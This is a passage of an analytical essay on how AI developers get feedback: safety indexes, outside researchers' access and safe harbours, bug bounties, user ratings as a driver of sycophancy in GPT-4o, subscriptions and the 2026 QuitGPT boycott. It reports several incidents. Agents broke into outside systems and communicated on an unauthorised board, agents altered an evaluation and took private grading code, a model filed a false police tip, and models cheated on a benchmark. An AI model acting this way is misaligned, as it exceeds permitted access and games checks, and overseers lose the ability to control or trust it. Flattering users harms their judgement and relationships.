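| Company | Transparency index, change from 2024 to 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
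|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | −14 | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the transparency index) | −6 | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | −29 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | not scored | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud (Alibaba in the transparency index) | first scored in 2025 | not graded | 0.87 |
| xAI | first scored in 2025 | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | first scored in 2025 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
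| Mistral | −37 | not graded | 0.33 |

Six of the seven companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2025 had a higher score a year later, while xAI's score nearly halved. Most of the gains are too small to mean much because the panel and some of the indicators had changed. The trend also depends on the starting date. Between December 2025 and July 2026, grades fell for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek and rose only for Meta.

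Meta's results also show why one ranking isn't enough, since a company can disclose less about how it built a model while doing more to check it for dangers. Meta's transparency score fell by almost half in 2025, yet the company rose from sixth to fourth in the safety index in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute credited it with a more detailed safety framework and more testing.

These rankings get attention. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the July results, including the experts' criticism that the leading companies had weakened earlier promises. It is less clear whether low scores worry the companies that get them. Five of eight companies answered the institute's survey for the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025), and five of nine answered for July 2026. xAI stopped answering. Mistral, which came last, replied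 that the index doesn't suit its approach of letting people download and modify its models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and all five placed in the middle of the transparency ranking. Wan and colleagues infer that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, rankings can stop a company from falling far behind its rivals without giving any company a reason to lead. The researchers don't expect market forces to improve transparency about training data, computing power or the effects of models after release.

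Both indexes rely heavily on what companies publish, but a newer ranking measures how models behave. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, and its co-founder Zico Kolter said he hoped it would start a "race to the top", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

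A gap that large is useful to buyers, and developers can't dismiss it as a matter of paperwork. But Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* notes, and an OpenAI model came first on this test. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The findings would be even more convincing if an unconnected group replicated them.

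### Access, permission and somewhere to report

Researchers can do this work only if they have access to the product people use. To test the ChatGPT app, research assistants working with Kirgis and colleagues had to copy every message by hand from one window to another. The app can also pass sensitive conversations to a different model, and researchers have no way to test that automatically on a large scale. They also need notice of changes, since an audit of GPT-5 from August 2025 was badly out of date by October.

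Outside researchers may also lack permission to test a product. To check whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice, they have to ask for it, which looks like misuse to the company. The company can close the account, and its terms of service may give it grounds to sue. Midjourney, for example, banned the film artist Reid Southen, who had been showing that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films.

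*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting serious faults before publishing them. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend their accounts. Because a company might favour friendly researchers, the paper suggested letting independent bodies such as universities decide who qualifies, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

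The promise would cover only people who follow the rules, and the company could keep all the safeguards in the model itself. These limits address the objection that criminals would claim to be researchers. The proposal had some effect before it was published. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security research to some research on model safety, although the scope remained unclear.

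Researchers then need somewhere to send what they find. Software companies have had procedures for handling such reports for decades, and some AI researchers have borrowed them. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT would sometimes print pieces of its training data, including personal details, if a user told it to repeat one word forever. They informed OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

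This worked because the researchers knew whom to contact and the fault resembled an ordinary security hole. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar route for faults of every kind: a standard report form, company programmes that accept a broad range of faults and protect the people who report them, and a shared centre that passes reports to everyone affected. The centre matters because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its rivals' models too, so telling only one developer leaves the others' users exposed.

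Companies offer something narrower. In 2023, OpenAI opened its first public bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding faults. It covered security holes but excluded harmful or false answers. In 2024, Anthropic began paying for ways to get around its models' safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, all the leading developers ran bounties of some kind by July 2026, and Meta's covered catastrophic risks.

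Such schemes suit faults that people can demonstrate in one exchange. Someone who finds that a chatbot has slowly become a suicidal person's only confidant hasn't broken any safeguard and may have nothing to submit. Developers also hire outside testers, but the institute's experts questioned how independent they were, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay theirs. Other companies disclosed little about whether testers may publish what they find.

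### Models that the public can't use

All these checks work only if outsiders can use the model. Developers also use models internally, often before release and sometimes without ever releasing them. During that time, customers can't report problems with the model and independent researchers can't send it questions. Of the nine companies in the July 2026 index, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and its internal use was already widespread before the testers finished.

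In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Guardian reported OpenAI's admission on 22 July, in an article that *OpenAI Report Card* links to. METR's later *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents were involved in the attack. They were among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another but that had been communicating on an unauthorised message board.

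Eight days after the Guardian's article, Anthropic made the first of several disclosures. By 9 September it had reported four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems.

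Nobody could have discovered these break-ins by using ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI would have struggled to keep its case secret because the target was another company, which had its own records and reason to ask questions. Once OpenAI disclosed the case, its rivals could expect journalists and customers to ask them about similar accidents. The order of events suggests that OpenAI's admission helped prompt the others, although Anthropic might have reported its cases anyway.

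An AI's unintended action can go unrecognized for months even when it affects people outside the company. In July a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a website run by the Philadelphia police, which marked it as spam. Anthropic included the case in a wider report on 9 October about unintended actions during its tests and internal use. The police had held the evidence since July without knowing what it was, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

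When an incident has no victim outside the company, the public depends entirely on the company to disclose it. On 19 July, five OpenAI agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code. The public knows this from OpenAI's own account, which Zvi quoted in *AI #195* in November. Nobody outside the developers can say how many similar incidents the developers have noticed but not disclosed, or have failed to notice.

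Evaluators who work inside a company could see some of these incidents as they happen. OpenAI promised in September to admit such evaluators, and by early December it had announced that it would allow what Zvi, in *AI #197*, called "at least some form of embedded evaluators". How much the public learns from them will depend on which systems they can inspect and whether they can publish findings that OpenAI would prefer to keep private.

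## How user ratings change a model, and when they make it less safe

Researchers have to persuade a developer to change a model, but users can change one without meaning to, because developers train models on user ratings. In April 2025, these ratings probably helped make a new version of ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### From a thumbs-up to a new model

Chatbot users can give an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, and sometimes they can choose which of two answers they prefer. The product also records how they use it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such data are used to train a model.

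OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text, and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each kind of score is called a reward signal. Some signals favour correct or safe answers, while others favour answers that users like. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

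OpenAI uses user preferences again before launch, in an A/B test that gives the new model to a small number of users and tracks their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons, and their usage. This is a weak check on a model trained on user ratings, because whatever earned a thumbs-up in training will probably earn one in the test too.

Ratings catch many faults. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a programmer can tell an answer was faulty when the code crashes. Someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister has no similar way to check the answer, and one that takes their side will feel better than one that doesn't.

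### How a change of weight reverses the result

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a weak business plan, and it can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The developer's main reward signal, which measures accuracy and helpfulness, scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. User ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. The total reward for each answer is a weighted average of its two scores.

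| Weight of user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| One third | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid answer when user ratings have a weight of 0.2, but the flattering answer when they have a weight of 0.4, even though the answers and users' opinions of them are the same. The switch comes at a weight of *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the candid answer's lead on the main signal and *b* is the flattering answer's lead on ratings. Here *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.4, so the switch comes at one third.

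The switching point therefore differs between conversations. On a factual question, the true answer might lead by 0.6 on the main signal, and ratings would need a weight of more than 0.6 to reverse the result. On a family quarrel, the candid answer might lead by only 0.05, and a weight of about 0.11 would be enough. A developer could raise the weight of ratings, see no damage on tests of mathematics or coding, and still produce a model that flatters people about their private lives.

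Real training shifts the probabilities of many possible answers instead of picking one of two. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer derives a reward score from people's comparisons of answers and then trains the model to score well. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes the answer less accurate, increases if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. In the paper's experiments, this imbalance predicted which way a model's behaviour would drift, so a developer could in principle check a reward signal for a bias towards flattery before training on it.

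### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen that memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

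The checks before launch mostly looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI also ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, including some about behaviour, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophantic behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on malicious users rather than on whether the model would endorse a sincere user's bad idea.

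OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". Some testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back the update despite favourable measurements. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

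The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the new behaviour. In one that Fortune reported, ChatGPT told a user they were claiming "identity as God" and called this "incredibly powerful". The writer Tim Urban joked that ChatGPT's feedback on his manuscript made him feel like Mark Twain. Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for three days in 2023, and Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, also warned about overly deferential chatbots, according to VentureBeat.

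By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let users choose between several personalities. On 2 May it added that it would make sycophancy tests part of its launch process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

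OpenAI's most important promise was to treat deception, unreliability, personality flaws and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only contrary evidence was testers' judgement. If OpenAI had applied that rule in April, the testers' unease could have stopped the update.

### Whether later models and rivals adopted the tests

OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored the model's answers for it and used the score as a reward signal. In the invented example, this would give the candid answer a bigger lead on the developer's side of the calculation, so user ratings would need more weight to reverse that lead.

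On OpenAI's fixed test for sycophancy, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons at length 0.040. In early trials with real users, the standard GPT-5 model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they fit what Kirgis and colleagues found.

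OpenAI continued to learn from user preferences. GPT-5 came with a router, a program that decides which model should answer each question, and OpenAI trains the router partly on which answers users prefer and when they switch models.

Later tests also covered users' emotional reliance on chatbots. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced test conversations about emotional reliance for an update launched in October 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of emotional reliance for users under 18, on which Astra did better than its predecessor.

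OpenAI's rivals also measure sycophancy. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on tests run with Petri, an auditing tool it has made public. Anthropic probably didn't need OpenAI's example, since its researchers had been publishing on sycophancy since 2022. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), introduced a set of 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing when it shouldn't.

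At least three large developers now have such tests, which is the start of a norm. But their scores aren't comparable, because each developer uses its own questions and grading. Meta's set is also a research tool, which doesn't commit the company to anything at launch. And a published score doesn't show whether a bad result would have delayed the release, as OpenAI promised it would.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

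If people always rewarded flattery, every developer that trained on ratings would face the same pressure to make its model flatter users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether people do this, using three public datasets of human choices between chatbot answers. They had a language model grade how much each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its grades matched the majority view of human judges on 92% of a test sample.

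The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public on an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

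The overall preference is weak, and some of it is harmless, since people should prefer an answer that agrees with them when they are right. The 23.4 points for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena are worrying. Voters there judge answers to their own questions, and they resemble ChatGPT's users more than paid annotators do. Their preference for agreement was also about twice as strong when the stakes were high as when they were low. The Community Alignment result suggests that a developer can avoid much of this bias by choosing different judges and asking them a different question.

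User ratings of Claude are also concerning. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example by confirming that a user was the target of a conspiracy. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The comparison is limited because users choose what to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply.

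The harm may also appear only after the user has rated the response. In about 50 conversations, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many said they regretted it immediately. If one of them had given the draft a thumbs-up before sending it, that rating would have stayed in the data. Such cases were rare. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential for this kind of distortion, and far fewer conversations about software did.

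*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on ratings can increase sycophancy. The researchers trained two versions of a Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbots' answers. Two years later, 530 of those people, from 52 countries, talked to these two versions, as well as the original model and one with personal information in its instructions, without knowing which was which. The participants preferred the two versions trained on ratings, which were also more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user.

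Ratings are not the only source of sycophancy, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Most of the sycophancy came from the text and example answers used earlier in training, which developers select.

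This doesn't rule out ratings as a cause in the GPT-4o case, where OpenAI added live feedback from a mass-market product to a model already in use. But it means a developer can't make a model candid just by ignoring user ratings. Developers also bear more of the responsibility, since they choose the training data and decide how much a rating counts.

### What flattering advice does to people

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, and found that on average the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer of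 each post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effects of sycophantic replies. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

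Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality across the experiments, trusted the sycophantic model more, and said they were more likely to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

That conclusion depends partly on the comparison with a critical chatbot. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed that chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may prefer a flattering chatbot to a harsh one and still prefer a fair-minded one to both. The experiments also had no group that made up its mind without AI, so they can't show whether talking to an ordinary chatbot is worse than talking to none.

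*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include such a group. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings on average. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite. The shift probably occurred because the chatbot also gave people useful information and some counterarguments.

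Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a second version that they had made more sycophantic. It moderated people's choices less, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. The evidence that they were less willing to use it again was weaker. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, they found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

These results make a general race towards flattery less likely, but they don't refute Cheng and colleagues. Choosing an investment differs from deciding whether to apologise to a friend, where the user's self-image is at stake and the friend isn't there to object. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared ordinary flattery with extra flattery, so their results don't show that users would choose a candid model over today's, and users may already get about as much validation as they want.

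One apparent remedy is to tell people that the chatbot flatters. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. One banner said the chatbot was an AI. Another said it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The third gave that same warning and added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

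The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their intention to use it again, but none of the labels reliably changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Warnings might therefore drive a few customers away from a flattering product without protecting the people who keep using it. The developer has to change the model to protect those users.

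### Ratings and complaints

In April 2025, ratings from the public probably pushed GPT-4o towards flattery, and the public's complaints exposed it. The same person could sincerely have submitted both, because a rating and a complaint express different judgements.

A rating usually comes from the person the answer flatters, right after they read it, and covers one answer or conversation. It gives no reason, and the developer can combine millions of ratings and train on the total without anybody reading the conversations. A complaint often comes from someone who has noticed a pattern over several days or seen another person's screenshot. The user ChatGPT congratulated on being God may have been delighted, but strangers who read the exchange were alarmed. Someone at the company also has to read and interpret a complaint.

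It also matters when users give their ratings. Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted in Fortune, compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the old one in taste tests and then angered customers. She guessed that users prefer flattery in a brief comparison but find it irritating in regular use. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction addresses this, but only for faults that users eventually notice. Someone who takes a model's advice not to apologise to a friend may stay satisfied with it for years, and the friend cannot rate the advice.

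Complaints also miss a lot. People protested when GPT-4o's flattery became absurd, but Cheng and colleagues found that an earlier version, from November 2024, also sided with people whom others judged to be in the wrong. That milder flattery caused no comparable outcry. Users can even demand the less safe product, as they did in August 2025, when OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

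## Paid subscriptions as a feedback channel

The subscribers who persuaded OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back could stop paying, which gave their complaints more weight than free users' complaints. But a subscription shows very little about what the subscriber likes or dislikes.

### What a payment shows

Giving a thumbs-up is free, whereas someone who pays $20 a month must expect the product to be worth at least that much. Payments are therefore better evidence of strong feeling than ratings. But they don't show how much more than $20 the product is worth to a subscriber, because someone who would happily pay $100 and someone about to cancel look the same in the billing records.

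Paid subscriptions also don't show what people are paying for. ChatGPT's $20 Plus plan now includes AI agents called dots, which watch a user's email and calendar and browse the web unprompted, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Subscribers pay the same price whether they want the agents, trust ChatGPT's answers, or forgot to cancel.

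Cancellations are just as hard to interpret. Attack of the Fanboy, retelling a report by MIT Technology Review, describes Alfred Stephen, a freelance programmer in Singapore who subscribed to ChatGPT to speed up his work. He grew frustrated with its code and rambling replies, then cancelled after learning that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated to a political committee supporting President Trump. Asked in a survey what OpenAI could have done to keep him, he answered, "Don't support the fascist regime." His answer was sincere, but it left out the bad code that had already nearly driven him away.

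A developer can also search its records for what departing customers had in common, such as slow replies or a run of refusals, but it will only find causes that were recorded. If it tests its model thoroughly for help with biological weapons, a typical subscriber sees no difference, so the developer can't learn from cancellations that customers value the tests. A needless refusal shows up immediately. A company that studies its cancellations carefully will therefore learn a lot about how its caution drives customers away, but little about the harm that caution prevents.

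### Subscribers, free users and businesses

OpenAI disclosed on 2 December 2026 that more than 100 million of ChatGPT's more than 1.2 billion weekly users pay for it, or about one in twelve. OpenAI had reported 50 million subscribers in February, but Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, points out that the earlier figure covered only consumer plans, while the new one includes business accounts. OpenAI hasn't published the split between consumer and business subscribers.

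If all 100 million paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was almost $50 billion in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Subscriptions might then supply about half of OpenAI's revenue, though this is a rough guess because some plans cost more than $20 and others less. A figure of $70 billion also circulated that month. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI had produced it for investors by copying Anthropic's accounting method, which counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies.

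Free users have some financial value too. OpenAI began showing them advertisements in early 2026, so it loses a little income when one leaves, but it also saves the cost of answering that person's questions. Free users matter more as potential subscribers and as part of the user totals that OpenAI reports to investors.

At Anthropic, consumers have much less financial power. In 2025, subscriptions brought in $789 million, about 17% of its revenue, and usage-based customers, mostly businesses, brought in about $3.8 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). On average, each of the five therefore paid about as much as nine million people on a $20 plan.

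So individual subscribers have more influence over OpenAI than over Anthropic, even though Anthropic relies more openly on the idea that the market rewards trustworthy AI. OpenAI may also be shifting toward business customers. Reuters' *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* reported that the company's business sales had more than doubled between July and late September 2026. Its consumer sales were also growing quickly, and were higher in that quarter than in all of 2025.

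### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

Most monthly subscriptions did not come up for renewal in those few days, so OpenAI was reacting to complaints and to the cancellations it could expect if it ignored them. In Hirschman's terms, voice (complaining) worked because the people complaining could credibly threaten exit (cancelling).

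The subscribers used this power on behalf of a model with a reputation for pleasing people, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) noted. The model did much worse than GPT-5 in Kirgis and colleagues' tests, even though it was not the withdrawn April update.

There were decent reasons to bring GPT-4o back. Its sudden removal disrupted the work of writers who had built their routines around it, and could also distress people who had become attached to it. But the people who depended most on the model agreeing with them probably had the strongest wish to keep paying for it, so their willingness to pay was a poor guide to whether it was good for them.

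GPT-4o stayed available for another six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates its following among paying customers. About one in 18 ChatGPT users was a subscriber at the time, so if only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, 0.1% of all users would be nearly 2% of subscribers. Most people also use a product's default model, so low usage doesn't show that the other users preferred GPT-4o's successor.

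OpenAI again gave its larger customers more time. According to its help pages, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

The subscribers only delayed the retirement, but they had a more lasting effect on later models. OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. In the same announcement, it promised to deal with unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses", which users had also complained about.

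A model can be warm without being sycophantic, just as a kind friend can tell you that you are wrong. Adjustable warmth could help reduce sycophancy if it gives people the tone they liked in GPT-4o without its tendency to agree with them. Outside researchers could check this by asking ChatGPT the same questions at each warmth setting and counting how often it endorses a bad idea.

### The boycott of 2026

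Six months after subscribers asked for GPT-4o back because they liked how it treated them, many people left ChatGPT over what OpenAI might help a government do to other people.

A campaign called QuitGPT started in January 2026 over Brockman's donation. It grew much faster at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified military systems. Hours before the agreement, Trump had ordered the government to stop using Anthropic, which wanted guarantees against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Capacity, *OpenAI CEO updates ‘opportunistic and sloppy’ Pentagon AI deal*, 2026).

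On 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT mobile app rose 295% from the day before. Downloads fell 13% that day and another 5% the next. One-star reviews rose 775%. These figures come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app usage, and appear in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026).

Claude reached first place in the US App Store the same day, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). It had been 131st at the end of January, according to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* (2026) reported that Anthropic made switching easier by releasing a tool that imports what another chatbot remembers about a user.

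These are large percentages, but they don't measure how many people left or how much money OpenAI lost. Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and many people who delete an app in anger install it again.

The campaign's own totals are even easier to misread. In early March, it said on its website that more than 2.5 million people had "taken action". TechRounder traced that number to an estimate that combined signatures on the site, shares on social media and data on app usage. Fox 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* also reported that it included people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or only shared news of the boycott. IBTimes UK described a smaller figure, 1.5 million, as the number of people who had pledged to delete the app, while MediaPost described it as the number of paid subscriptions cancelled.

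The organisers later gave a much lower estimate of cancellations. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the whistleblower support group Psst.org, they said that 4.5 million people had joined the movement and that it had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations, or about one for every 22 people who joined. Psst.org hadn't verified either number, and it still wrote in its introduction that over four million people had cancelled.

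The organisers also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so the claim could not be checked against a share price.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI amended the agreement within three days. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the original terms, which prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but left unclear how much monitoring was allowed. On 2 March OpenAI added that the military may not intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying personal data from companies that collect it. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

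This improves the text, since governments can learn a great deal about people from data that anyone can buy. But the new terms cover only intentional or deliberate surveillance, and intent is hard for an outsider to prove. The update added nothing on weapons. The existing clause bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control.

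According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled explanations raised further doubts about what it would do for the government. The new terms may not have been in force when OpenAI announced them. On 3 March, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) relayed a report that nobody had formally signed them yet.

Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He also wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to announce it, according to MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026).

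Customers were partly responsible for the change, but employees were pressing OpenAI at the same time. Almost 500 people at OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter on the dispute (Townhall, 2026). Altman's public statement copied a message he had first posted internally, so he was evidently trying to persuade his own staff. Lost revenue can't have been the main reason for the change, because three days of cancellations would barely have affected OpenAI's accounts.

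QuitGPT's organisers had asked for considerably more. They wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political committees, and the company to bar the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They also wanted proof that these demands had been met. OpenAI met part of the surveillance demand but conceded nothing on donations, and the organisers continued the boycott. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* found QuitGPT still active in mid-2026, after reports that OpenAI had taken a first confidential step towards selling shares to the public.

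### Whether people stayed away

Claude's share of users kept growing after its surge in downloads faded. Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO* cites Apptopia figures showing that monthly American downloads rose from almost 670,000 in January to a peak of 7.42 million in March, then fell to 3.26 million in September, still nearly five times the January figure.

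How far ChatGPT fell depends heavily on what one counts.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users of AI apps in the US (Apptopia) | 41.8% in January 2026, 30.7% in September | 1.4% in January 2026, 14.9% in September |
| Visits to AI assistants' websites worldwide (Similarweb) | 71.8% in October 2025, 56.4% in September 2026 | 2.3% in October 2025, 9.6% in September 2026 |
| Website and app sessions across six chatbots (Graphite) | More than 81% in September 2026 | Not given |

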